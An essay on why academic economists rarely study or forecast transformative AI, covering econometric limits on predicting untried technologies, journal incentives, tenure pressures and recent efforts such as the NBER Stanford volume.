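A structural paper comes closest, and Noy and Noy consider this kind the most flexible of the three. The economist would need the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The economist could estimate it from past data, but those data come from decades when machines took over some tasks and people moved to others. A referee could reasonably ask why the elasticity should stay the same once machines can do those other tasks too.

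To answer the referee, the economist might cite trends in what AI systems can do, forecasts by AI researchers, and interviews with managers about how quickly they adopt new software. Noy and Noy would welcome this. They write that economists usually disregard evidence that falls short of the causal standard, whereas a Bayesian approach lets any observation raise or lower the probability of a hypothesis. They argue that even weak evidence can be very informative when there is very little to begin with. But a journal that excludes such material as main evidence would still reject the paper.

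The project would probably also need a computer scientist as a co-author, and perhaps a book to explain the argument, neither of which would help much with tenure. One article with the general proof and another on robots would help more, so an ambitious young economist has good reason to write those and drop the forecast.

Noy and Noy give similar examples. They think economists should develop better forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and study which institutions would best protect people's welfare if AI began to improve itself rapidly, but they expect both projects to be too speculative for journals. They noted in 2022 that the papers on advanced AI by prominent economists, including an earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's, were all unpublished working papers or book chapters.

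In 2024 an American Economic Association journal published Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, which asks how great a risk of human extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. It is a theory paper that explores what follows from different growth rates and risks without forecasting either. The papers from the Stanford conference on transformative AI are book chapters rather than journal articles.

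### What economists want to study

Akerlof and the Noys might be unusual among economists in their discontent. For *What's Worth Knowing?*, Andre and Falk (2021) surveyed almost 10,000 economic researchers around the world and asked part of the sample about ten trade-offs, including one between causal identification and the importance of the question. Respondents could choose "Current state is about right" or ask for slightly, moderately or much more of either side.

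Depending on the trade-off, 13 to 31 percent of respondents were satisfied with current practice, and on average 79 percent wanted a change. Most wanted economics to be more relevant to policy, even if that meant less causal identification. Most also wanted more research that was risky or disruptive, or that drew on other disciplines.

Editors and referees at the leading journals largely agreed, which is puzzling because they could change the rules themselves. In a revised version of *What's Worth Knowing?*, Andre and Falk (2025) looked for an explanation in a second survey of about 1,100 economists. Many said that publishing well or improving their job prospects was central to how they chose projects. Most underestimated how many colleagues wanted change, and most believed that conventional papers were easier to publish. Economists may therefore keep producing work that most of them want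 less of, because each expects the others to reward it.

The survey supports Akerlof's complaint about economics in general, but it is weaker evidence about AI, which its trade-off questions did not mention. Someone who wants economists to ask more important questions may be thinking of inequality or public health. Respondents also wanted more work on public economics and economic history. An economist who would accept weaker evidence on a tax reform might still reject a forecast about AI in the 2040s.

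### Experiments with existing AI tools

Experiments with existing AI tools can provide the causal evidence economists prefer, and economists have run many of them. In one of the first, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let a random half use ChatGPT. Access cut the average time by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent. *Science* published the results in July 2023 as *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

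The customer-support study took longer to reach a journal. The company began introducing its assistant before ChatGPT existed. By the time the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the top five economics journals, published the article in 2025, the assistant was several generations out of date.

Later studies have covered more demanding work and larger parts of the labour market. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments with 4,867 software developers and found that an AI coding assistant increased the number of tasks they completed by 26 percent. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found the opposite in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers, working on projects they knew well, took 19 percent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR then tried to repeat the experiment with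 newer tools, but said in February 2026 that the new results were unreliable. Many programmers were unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI, so the tasks left in the experiment were no longer typical.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. It found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects above 1 percent. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen relative to that of other workers.

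Joel Becker (writing as joelbkr) is a former economist who worked on METR's first experiment. In *Economists, mobilize*, Becker argues that most of this research studies "yesterday's AI" and is far from the most important questions, which include how soon AI will sharply speed up AI research itself. Becker still wants economists to run experiments, and the first item on Becker's list of neglected work is randomised trials of AI in real technical jobs, whose results would help to show how close that speed-up is.

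Economists can also use results from experiments on existing tools directly in a growth forecast. If a tool saves 25 percent of the labour on tasks that make up 20 percent of all work, it saves 5 percent of labour overall. The Penn Wharton projection relies on a similar calculation, which produces a level effect. To forecast a lasting rise in the growth rate, an economist would also have to estimate which further tasks later systems will take over, and an experiment on customer support provides very little evidence about that.

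### How much the preference explains

Economists have good reasons to insist on causal designs, and research on AI provides good examples. The programmers in METR's first experiment believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had slowed them down. A researcher who had only asked them would have got the direction of the effect wrong. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can also mislead, because well-run firms may adopt it first. Noy and Noy write that economists are much less likely than other social scientists to mistake a correlation for a cause. They do not claim that the profession's norms are harmful on average, but they want economists to apply them less rigidly.

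The preference is strongest in empirical work on jobs, health and development, where few people would be making long-run growth forecasts anyway. Macroeconomists publish plenty of theory and structural models, and Noy and Noy think economists have done well with abstract models of long-run growth and catastrophic risk. So a demand for causal evidence cannot be the main reason why those growth theorists who ignored transformative AI did so. It better explains why so few economists used the theory to make numerical estimates.

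Noy and Noy's evidence is limited. They admit to generalising broadly about the profession, and they do not compare how journals treat papers on advanced AI with how they treat equally good papers on other subjects. A shortage of published papers could also mean that few economists wrote any. Noy and Noy consider two possible reasons for this, that most economists had not heard of longtermist ideas and that governments and international institutions were not asking for such research. They accept that both play a part but doubt that publicity or money would be enough, because most economists would rather have an article in a top-five journal than a large grant.

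Official forecasters also leave transformative AI out of their baselines, even though they don't need to publish in those journals and Noy and Noy describe economists outside universities as relatively free of academic norms. Academic preferences can still affect these forecasters through the research available to them. CBO looks for studies of an effect's size before adding it to the forecast, and most such studies of AI concern tools that people already use.

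## Why past data cannot settle the effect of an untried technology

Even with looser standards of evidence, economists would have no data on the effects of transformative AI, because no economy has ever had it. Since at least the 1950s, econometricians, who apply statistics to economic questions, have studied how to forecast the effects of untried changes. They have worked out when past data can provide the answer and when the answer depends on an assumption.

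### The missing half of the comparison

A treatment effect is the difference between an outcome with a treatment and the same outcome without it. Let Y₁ be a country's output with transformative AI and Y₀ its output without. The effect is then Y₁ − Y₀. Let D equal 1 if the country has the technology and 0 if it does not. The output that statisticians record is

Y = D·Y₁ + (1 − D)·Y₀

Nobody can observe Y₁ and Y₀ for the same country at the same time, so researchers compare treated cases with similar untreated ones. Heckman and Vytlacil (2005), in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects, and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, write the condition for this as

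0 < Pr(D = 1 | X) < 1

Here X stands for characteristics such as age, industry or income. The condition, which econometricians call overlap, requires both treated and untreated cases for every kind of person, firm or country that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. The study of customer-support staff met this condition because some staff had the AI assistant while others were still waiting for it.

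For transformative AI, D is 0 in every country and every year on record, so the equation reduces to Y = Y₀. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of Y₀ more precise but, without further assumptions, would give no information about Y₁.

Overlap could also fail after transformative AI arrives. Heckman and Vytlacil point out that the treatment-effect approach does not help with policies in which everyone takes part. If AI transformed all economies at about the same time, no untreated economy would remain for comparison.

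In *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (2010), the economist James Heckman distinguishes three problems in policy evaluation: measuring the effect of a past policy where it was tried, predicting the effect of that policy in a new setting, and predicting the effect of a policy that nobody has tried. For AI, these could be measuring how an AI assistant affected support staff, predicting how it would affect nurses, and predicting the effect of systems that could replace both groups of workers.

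Heckman writes that every day policy analysts have to forecast the effects of untried policies, and that methods modelled on experiments do not address this task. His lecture slides *Econometric Causality* (2023) make one exception, for a demonstration programme that carries out the policy. But a demonstration of transformative AI in one town would reveal little about its effect on national wages or interest rates, because the town would still trade with an economy that lacked the technology.

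### Marschak's new tax

In 1953 the economist Jacob Marschak described how to forecast the effect of a tax that no government had imposed. Heckman (1999) recounts the argument in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*. A tax on a product changes the price buyers pay, and prices have changed before for other reasons. An economist who knows how buyers and sellers respond to prices can therefore predict how they will respond to the tax.

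Suppose, with invented numbers, that buyers want 60 − 2P units at a price of P, and sellers supply 3P units. Without a tax, the two quantities are equal at a price of 12, and people trade 36 units. Now the government adds a 50 percent tax, so buyers pay 1.5 times what sellers receive:

60 − 2 × 1.5P = 3P

Sellers now receive 10, buyers pay 15, and sales fall to 30 units. The economist has forecast the effect of an untried policy from two relationships estimated before the policy existed.

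The method needs reliable estimates of those relationships, a link between the new policy and something that has varied in the past, and enough of that variation. If buyers have paid prices between 10 and 16, a 50 percent tax keeps the price within that range. A 400 percent tax would raise it to about 23. Marschak assumed that demand would still follow the same straight line at that price, but the past data could not show whether it would.

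The link between past data and an untried change can be indirect. Heckman gives the example of predicting how many more people would go to college if graduates earned more, in a country where the financial return to college has never changed. If tuition fees have varied, economists can use people's response to fees, because a dollar less in fees should have the same effect on the decision as a dollar more in expected earnings.

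Marschak also noted that a forecaster often needs to know only a few of an economy's parameters, or a ratio between two of them. For transformative AI, one of the most important parameters is how easily machines can replace workers. But Heckman warns that no econometric model can forecast the effect of a change if nothing in past experience corresponds to it.

### Forecasting BART's passengers

The best-known success of this approach is a forecast for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway around San Francisco. Before the railway opened, the economist Daniel McFadden, who shared the 2000 Nobel prize with Heckman, predicted how many commuters would use it. *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden 2002) describes the work.

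Planners at the time mostly used "gravity models", which predicted the number of trips between two districts from their size and the travel time between them. These models were little help in predicting the use of a new kind of transport. McFadden instead modelled each traveller's choice, using details such as the walk to the bus stop and the wait for the bus.

In such a model, each way of travelling gets a score, V, based on its cost, travel time and other features. The economist estimates how much each feature matters from the choices people already make. The expected share of commuters who take the train is then

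e^V(train) / [e^V(car) + e^V(bus) + e^V(train)]

Suppose the car scores 0 and the bus −1. Without a train, 73 percent of people drive and 27 percent take the bus. If the planned train's fare, speed and stations give it a score of −2, the model predicts that 9 percent of people will take it, although nobody has ridden it yet.

McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, then reinterviewed those from the larger 1973 survey in 1975, when the trains were running.

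| Journey to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8 percent | 59.9 percent |
| Carpool | 22.9 percent | 21.7 percent |
| Bus | 14.9 percent | 12.2 percent |
| BART | 6.3 percent | 6.2 percent |

Officials had forecast that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. ACCESS Magazine (2016) reports that BART expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400.

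The 0.1-point error for BART makes the model look better than it was. McFadden admits that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. Even so, its forecast was far closer than the official one. In *Interview with James Heckman*, Heckman names McFadden as one of two economists whose example showed that such forecasts were possible.

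BART was much easier to forecast than transformative AI. It was new to the region, but fares, journey times and walking distances were already familiar features of travel. The team could describe the railway in detail because it was already under construction. Its opening also left wages, incomes and most prices in the region roughly unchanged. Transformative AI would change all three, and nobody can yet list its features and costs.

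### How similar models diverge

The elasticity of substitution between machines and workers, σ, has an exact meaning. If workers become 1 percent more expensive relative to machines, firms raise the ratio of machines to workers by σ percent. Economists often use a production function in which this number is constant:

Y = [α·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is machine input, L is labour and α is the weight on machines. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the one used in growth accounting, without the productivity factor A. Suppose that α is one third, that K, L and Y all start at 1, and that labour stays fixed. If machine input rises by 10 percent, output rises by 3.13 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, by 3.23 percent with an elasticity of 1, and by 3.28 percent with an elasticity of 2. Larger increases give very different results:

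| Machine input | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 2.15 | 2.96 |
| 100 | 1.49 | 4.64 | 16 |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 0.5, labour limits output to less than 1.5 times its starting level, however many machines are added, whereas with an elasticity of 2 output keeps growing with the machines. But after a 10 percent increase in machines, the lowest and highest results for output growth differ by only 0.15 percentage points. Statistical agencies usually publish growth to the nearest tenth of a point and often revise it later by more than that.

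Economists can estimate the elasticity better by looking at incomes as well as output, because the effect on incomes is easier to detect. In the same example, a 10 percent increase in machines lowers capital's share of income from 33.3 percent to 31.3 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, and raises it to 34.4 percent if the elasticity is 2. Trammell and Korinek conclude from published estimates that the elasticity between capital and labour is currently no higher than one.

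This would settle much of the argument if the elasticity were sure to stay the same. But transformative AI, as Trammell and Korinek define it, would raise the elasticity, so the dispute is about the elasticity's future value.

Even a present-day elasticity can be hard to estimate. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily researchers' work at AI companies can substitute for the computing power used in experiments. This elasticity affects whether AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves at an explosive rate without more hardware. In their model, that is plausible if the elasticity is above one. If it is below one, limited computing power stops the process unless new ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible.

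Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from four companies. A model based on total research computing power gave an elasticity of 2.58. A model based on how many experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest systems gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. The models accounted for 86 and 98 percent of the variation in the data, respectively. The same data therefore support either conclusion, depending on a modelling choice that they could not settle. The data were also rough, since they assumed that every company always used one third as much computing power for research as for training. More than a year later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still left the possible shortage of computing power for experiments to future research.

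In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng prove that the farther a question lies from the available data, the more its answer can depend on the choice of model. Their *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007) gives a simple example. If a straight-line model implies that one more year of education raises a salary by $1,000, it also implies that fifty more years would raise it by $50,000.

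Standard confidence intervals give little warning when a forecast goes far beyond the data, because statisticians calculate them assuming the model is right. King and Zeng found that the questions in a well-known study of United Nations peacebuilding were too far from its data to be answered reliably. This problem arose even with events that had occurred many times, so a forecast of output with a hundred times as many machines needs much more caution.

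### Parameters that change with the economy

Marschak's method assumes that relationships estimated in the past will still hold under the new policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that they often will not, because people change their behaviour when their circumstances change. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

One of Lucas's examples is the link between inflation and output. Suppose firms expect prices to rise by 2 percent a year. If prices rise by 4 percent instead, each firm mistakes part of the increase for stronger demand for its own product and produces more. In past data, higher inflation will therefore go with higher output. If the government then aims for 4 percent inflation every year, firms come to expect it and the extra output disappears, so an accurate estimate of the past relationship gives a wrong forecast of the new policy's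 effect.

Lucas also argued that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that its long-run simulations are right. A forecasting office that predicts well two years ahead may therefore be no better than others at predicting 2050.

People's response to transformative AI could matter as much as the technology itself. Today's saving rates and education choices reflect an expectation that wages will grow slowly and that most people will live on them. If people expected machines to take over most work, they might save far more, or see less reason to train for a profession. Trammell and Korinek note that the saving rate could move either way as returns on capital rise.

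The Lucas critique holds that policy changes shift the parameters of macroeconomic models. Heckman calls the evidence for this mixed at best, but writes that the supply shocks of the 1970s definitely disturbed those parameters. Lucas's argument was mainly about policy and expectations, but he suggested in a footnote that a random walk, a series of unpredictable steps, probably described the effect of technological change on production well. That may be true of ordinary technology, but it does not help anticipate a large change in one direction.

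Some parameters do not affect the data until the economy reaches a threshold. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, firms can build robots that do everything workers do, but at first the robots cost too much. As the economy accumulates capital, wages rise until robots become worth building. With capital's share at one third, this happens when capital per worker reaches half the cost of a robot that replaces one worker.

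Suppose capital per worker is $300,000. If such a robot costs $1 million, firms will start building robots when capital per worker reaches $500,000. If it costs $10 million, they will wait until capital per worker reaches $5 million. Output, wages and investment are the same in both cases until capital per worker reaches $500,000, so before then an economist could not use economic statistics to tell which case is true, but could use engineers' estimates of robot costs.

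Experiments on AI tools have a related weakness, because companies often replace the systems before a journal publishes the results. A series of experiments on successive systems would be better. If one system cut the time for a task by 15 percent, the next by 25 and the next by 40, economists would have some evidence about the trend. They would still have to extrapolate from these time savings to firms that need no workers.

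It may eventually become hard to find a control group, as METR found when many programmers were unwilling to do some tasks without AI. Those tasks were starting to lack overlap, meaning comparable cases both with and without AI.

### What economists can use instead

Economists can forecast the effect of an untried technology in several ways, each of which adds something to the data. A structural model adds explicit assumptions about behaviour, which critics can challenge one by one but cannot always test. Heckman explains that when economists add just enough assumptions to get a single answer, no data can test those assumptions, because different sets of them fit the same facts. Heckman also calls the empirical record of structural models mixed at best, though the BART forecast shows that they can do well in favourable conditions.

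An economist could also publish a range. Charles Manski developed methods for finding bounds, the lowest and highest answers consistent with the data and stated assumptions. Suppose 60 percent of adults have jobs. With transformative AI, the figure must lie between 0 and 100 percent, so the effect must lie between a fall of 60 percentage points and a rise of 40. This range is certain to be correct but not very useful. If the economist also assumes that transformative AI will not increase employment, the range narrows to between a fall of 60 points and no change. Readers who reject that assumption can still use the wider range.

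Output has no natural maximum, so any useful bounds on it require assumptions. In the example with a hundred times as many machines, an economist who assumes only that the elasticity lies between 0.5 and 2 finds that output rises to between 1.49 and 16 times its original level. The point estimate of 4.64 is more precise only because it assumes an elasticity of one.

American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had reorganised their plants. Computers, too, were in wide use long before US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. These cases are good evidence that firms adapt slowly to a new technology, but weaker evidence about the eventual size of AI's effect, because most work still required people after both technologies spread.

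Growth forecasts depend heavily on the historical comparison chosen. Someone who starts with electricity will expect growth to stay near its modern rate. Trammell and Korinek note that world growth accelerated with the Industrial Revolution, so it could do so again. Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are largely disagreements about how to read the history of technology. That history can mislead people whether or not they expect a break from the trend. Fisher and Severini cite the historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

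Suppose a Bayesian forecaster starts by treating elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2 as equally likely for an economy with advanced AI. Machine input then rises by 10 percent and measured output by 3.28 percent, with a typical measurement error of half a percentage point. An elasticity of 2 predicts exactly this result, but the probability of that elasticity rises only from 33.3 to 33.9 percent, so the observation is very weak evidence.

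Evidence from outside the growth statistics could change the forecast more. Suppose AI systems start doing work that most people thought only humans could do. Suppose also that the forecaster judges this three times as likely if the future elasticity is 2 as if it is 0.5, and twice as likely if it is 1 as if it is 0.5. The probabilities become 50 percent for an elasticity of 2, 33 percent for 1 and 17 percent for 0.5. Expected output with a hundred times as many machines rises from 7.4 to 9.8.

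But the "three times" and "twice" are judgements, as were the starting probabilities. Forecasters who began far apart may stay far apart for a long time. Bayes' rule also doesn't change the relative odds of two possibilities that predict the same evidence, as with the robots costing $1 million and $10 million before the threshold.

### A wide range or a zero

The lack of data is a good reason not to publish a confident estimate of the effect of transformative AI. This applies equally to a forecast of 20 percent growth and a forecast that growth will stay at 2 percent. Forecasters can instead give a wide range and state the assumptions behind each end.

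Past data do not justify giving the possibility zero weight. In the production example, zero weight means certainty that AI will never raise the elasticity above one, which past data cannot establish. Under Bayes' rule, a probability of exactly zero also stays at zero whatever evidence arrives, while a probability of 1 percent can grow.

A forecaster can still consider transformative AI very unlikely, and a budget office can still publish a central path without it. But the forecaster has to justify the low probability with an argument about the technology and the economy, for example that some essential tasks will always need people.

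## Journals, referees and careers in economics

Young economists choose their projects with tenure in mind. An assistant professor at an American university usually has about six years to earn a permanent job, and normally has to leave if they don't get it. Even an economist who thinks a project on transformative AI matters more has to weigh it against safer projects they could do in those years.

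### The top five journals and tenure

In *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, Heckman and Moktan (2020) studied the careers of tenure-track economists hired by the 35 leading US departments. Publishing in the top five journals strongly influenced who received tenure and how quickly. Young economists who were surveyed also saw these publications as important for tenure. An economist able to publish in these journals might have earned tenure anyway, so the journals' own influence could be smaller than it looks. Even so, young economists' beliefs about tenure affect their choices. Heckman and Moktan also found that many influential articles appear in other journals, which makes publication in the top five an unreliable test of good work.

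Noy and Noy say these rewards discourage other kinds of publication, including articles in *Nature* and *Science*. They add that editors from very few American departments control most of the top five journals, so a small group largely decides which research counts as interesting.

In *Publishing Economics* (2022), Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson put the average acceptance rate at the top five at 6 percent. Suppose an economist writes four papers before the tenure decision and sends each one to all five journals in turn. If every submission had an independent 6 percent chance, the probability of at least one acceptance would be

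1 − 0.94²⁰ = 0.71

If an unfamiliar topic halved each submission's chance of acceptance, the probability would fall to 46 percent. Real odds vary widely with the author and the paper, and no one has measured how the topic of transformative AI affects them. Still, fairly mild reluctance among editors could lead a young economist to choose another topic.

### Two years from submission to acceptance

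Publication is also slow. Hadavand and colleagues used records of 241 articles from 2012 and 2013 in three of the top five journals, plus published dates from two more leading economics journals. The average article took over two years from submission to acceptance, or just under 25 months according to the World Bank's Development Impact blog. The average was slightly more than one year at three leading journals in political science and psychology, and six months at *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Economics was no faster in 2020. These figures exclude time spent at journals that rejected the paper first.

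Much of the delay comes from revision. The editor sends a paper to referees, usually anonymous economists in the same field, who ask for changes. The typical article goes through three rounds, and nearly a quarter of articles go through a fourth. Authors cause part of the delay. For the slowest articles, they spent 26 months on revisions, while the journals took 18.

According to Noy and Noy, referees increasingly expect a paper to contain both theory and evidence. A theorist can add tax data to a paper on taxes, but has no comparable data for a paper on an economy without human workers.

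Universities give little credit for a paper that is still under revision, because journals eventually reject many of them. An economist who starts a job in September 2026 and faces a tenure decision six years later should therefore submit the most important papers by the summer of 2030, and earlier if the first journal might reject them.

AI companies work much faster than academic economics. *The actual AI problem in academic economics* (2026) mentions spending three to five years on a project before referees judge it. If a study began in June 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, and took three years of research and 25 months of refereeing, a journal would have accepted it in July 2025, a month before OpenAI released GPT-5.

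Economists reduce the effect of publication delays by circulating working papers long before journals publish them. But working papers have not passed peer review, and Hadavand and colleagues note that universities and the press trust them less. There are also so many that readers struggle to keep up.

Slow publication does the most damage to empirical studies of existing AI tools. A proof about what happens to wages when machines can do all work remains valid when a new model is released. If publication time were the only concern, a young economist should prefer theory about future AI to an experiment with this year's chatbot. Pure theory is also common in the journals, making up 35 percent of the 241 articles. If papers on transformative AI have trouble in the journals, neither slow publication nor a lack of space for theory can be the reason.

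### Growiec's rejections

Jakub Growiec, an economics professor who came to the subject from growth theory, wrote a paper with Klaus Prettner on scenarios of economic growth and human extinction under transformative AI. Growiec reports that conference and seminar audiences received it well, but that editors at seven journals rejected it without sending it to referees, which economists call a desk rejection. One was *Futures*, a journal about the study of the future, whose editors replied that the topic was outside its scope.

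An eighth journal did send the paper to referees, who recommended rejection. One complained that the probabilities of extinction were "highly subjective" and lacked empirical support. The same referee found the definitions of AI alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals people intend) too abstract, and the assumption that humanity could never reverse an AI takeover too absolute. The second referee also thought the paper lacked factual support.

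Growiec answers that the probabilities are deliberately subjective, since there are no past instances of humanity losing control of AI and dying out from which to measure them. The paper's main argument does not depend on a particular probability, because in most of its cases even a very small chance of extinction justifies spending more on prevention.

A rough calculation shows how that can be true. US government agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, and removing a 0.1 percent risk is still worth $10,000. This makes the referees' complaint about the exact probability weaker than it sounds. However, deciding how much to spend also requires knowing how much the money would reduce the risk, and there are no data on that.

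The seven desk rejections are not strong evidence of prejudice against the topic. In 2026 the World Bank's blog reported an average desk-rejection rate of 74 percent for a group of field journals, which each specialise in one branch of economics. At that rate, an ordinary paper would have a 12 percent chance of being desk-rejected seven times out of seven. At the 39 percent rate that the American Economic Association reported for its main journal in 2021, the chance would be about 0.1 percent. Growiec names only one of the journals, so we can't easily tell which rate is closer.

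The referees' reasons are better evidence, because they are what one would expect from economists who strongly prefer data. But Growiec is the only source for them and has an obvious interest in the matter. An independent reader might have found other faults in the paper.

Growiec believes the problem is general. Journals prefer empirical work, which for AI always describes an outdated system, and Growiec suspects that the idea of extinction frightens editors. Growiec also reports that referees dislike unfamiliar models and that small changes to established ones are far easier to publish. The psychologist in the student's online discussion, *Why does AGI occur almost nowhere, not even just as a remark*, had a similar impression.

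Other experience is more encouraging. Another researcher replied to Growiec that, after many rejections, about ten of their own papers on transformative AI had passed peer review. Growiec's *Existential risk from transformative AI* (2024) also passed, and appeared in a Lithuanian university's journal. It argues that such AI will probably arrive within one to four decades and will either greatly accelerate growth or end human civilisation. Even the most alarming version of the subject can therefore be published, but not necessarily in a journal that would help a young economist get tenure.

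### Counting the papers

Nobody appears to have counted the articles on transformative AI in the leading journals. A count would be better evidence than anyone's recollections, but it should also include the number of submissions, because a journal that receives three papers on a subject and publishes one is not neglecting it.

The available counts of papers cover AI in general rather than transformative AI. *Mapping the Landscape of the Economics of AI Literature*, in the *Journal of Economic Surveys*, sorted more than 4,600 papers by topic and found that they concentrate on supply chains, labour markets and large language models. AIEcon Paper's *Most-cited AI papers across Economics & Business* (2026), an anonymous compilation, lists 150 papers from 2020 to 2026. Only 8 appeared in a top-five journal, and 125 appeared in business and field journals. This is weak evidence that the top five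 are unusually reluctant to publish work on AI, since they publish only a small part of all economic research.

Working papers show what economists are writing before editors choose among them. RePEc, an online archive of economic research, sends out a weekly selection of papers on AI, *New Economics Papers on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which listed sixteen papers on 22 June and twenty-two a week later. The first few titles in each issue cover topics such as people's trust in AI, the demand for digital skills and how algorithms play the prisoner's dilemma. None of these titles mentions AGI or transformative AI. Two partial lists are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that most economists who study AI write about existing systems from the start, rather than after an editor has rejected bolder work.

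Some economists may not write papers on transformative AI because they expect journals to reject them. Even a full count of submissions would therefore understate the journals' effect.

### Whether seniority explains the exceptions

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, on growth and the risk of extinction, is the best-known exception. Growiec thinks that Jones, a leading growth theorist at Stanford, used a "stellar reputation" to get the warning into a top journal. The article also has a short, general model and precise results, which economists like. One case cannot show whether his reputation or the model mattered more.

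*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2025), a paper on job losses from AI, is another exception. It first circulated through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) and appeared about a year later, in 2026, in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, one of the main journals for macroeconomists. That is a short gap by the standards of the field. Journals evidently accept papers on large employment effects of AI when the author can fit those effects into a standard framework.

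Seniority does not guarantee success, as Growiec's case shows. It mainly provides security, since seven rejections would not endanger a tenured professor's career as they would a doctoral student's. But few economists have turned to transformative AI once they had tenure, which suggests that fear of losing a job is not the main obstacle. By then they have spent a decade or more on other subjects and have students who still need jobs. Some also do not think transformative AI is important.

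### Looking like a crank

Some economists may keep quiet about transformative AI to protect their reputations. In *Economists, mobilize*, Becker argues that it is worth being thought a crank by colleagues, because the possible benefits are large and the colleagues' view will soon be untenable. Becker claims to know tenured professors in top-ten departments who privately agree.

Becker hopes for a preference cascade, in which people who have hidden their opinion discover that others share it and many speak up at once. A few private conversations cannot show whether enough economists are hiding a belief in transformative AI for this to happen.

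Becker compares economists' reactions with the family's laughter when Becker arrived in Britain in March 2020 wearing gloves and a mask. The essay also quotes Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluator METR, who puts the chance that AI will surpass people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years at over 10 percent. Cunningham argues that this would be an unprecedented shock, so the profession should treat it as urgently as the Second World War or COVID-19.

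Economists who take transformative AI seriously can now leave universities. Becker notes that many of the most influential researchers on the economics of AI are former academics, or people who would once have become one. Cunningham is an example. Anton Korinek, a professor at the University of Virginia, was on leave at the AI company Anthropic in mid-2026.

Jobs outside academia make a failed academic career less damaging, and economists inside AI companies can see data that outsiders cannot. But former academics no longer vote on tenure or supervise doctoral students, and few of them edit journals, so their departure could leave the profession's habits unchanged while research on transformative AI continues elsewhere. Economists who work for AI companies also have a financial interest in the technology, which gives sceptical colleagues a reason to discount their forecasts.

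### The Stanford volume

The clearest change has come from the top of the profession. The NBER held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017, and the resulting volume, published in 2019, was mainly about systems that did one task well. When the NBER returned to the subject at Stanford in September 2025, the organisers told participants that economists needed to "radically increase" their attention to AI, and asked them to imagine millions of systems at least as capable as the best human minds, working 10 to 100 times faster.

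Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026) have edited the papers into a book, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, for the University of Chicago Press. Benjamin Jones asks how much AI could speed up research, and finds that experiments, regulatory approval and people's willingness to adopt new things would still limit the pace. Pascual Restrepo's chapter describes an economy with AGI in which a person's wage approaches the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Labour's share of income then tends to zero, even if people keep some jobs.

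Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre used existing data to measure which American workers are exposed to AI and which could most easily adapt to losing a job. The more exposed workers are often better able to adapt, but 7.2 million workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt.

*The Economics of Transformative AI* lists among its contributors Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate, and Susan Athey, a former president of the American Economic Association. It also includes junior researchers, several of them writing with established professors. An invited volume lets junior researchers publish without going through the usual referees, though it counts less toward tenure than a journal article.

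The organisers also proposed further research in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), which sets out nine "Grand Challenges". These include familiar subjects for economists, such as growth and income distribution, and less familiar ones, such as AI safety and who will hold decision-making power. The published version appeared in November 2026 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists.

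Official forecasters would still need a probability for transformative AI, which Agrawal and colleagues describe only as a "non-zero probability scenario".

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 the three editors and Cunningham published a statement with more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that nearly 2,000 people had signed within days.

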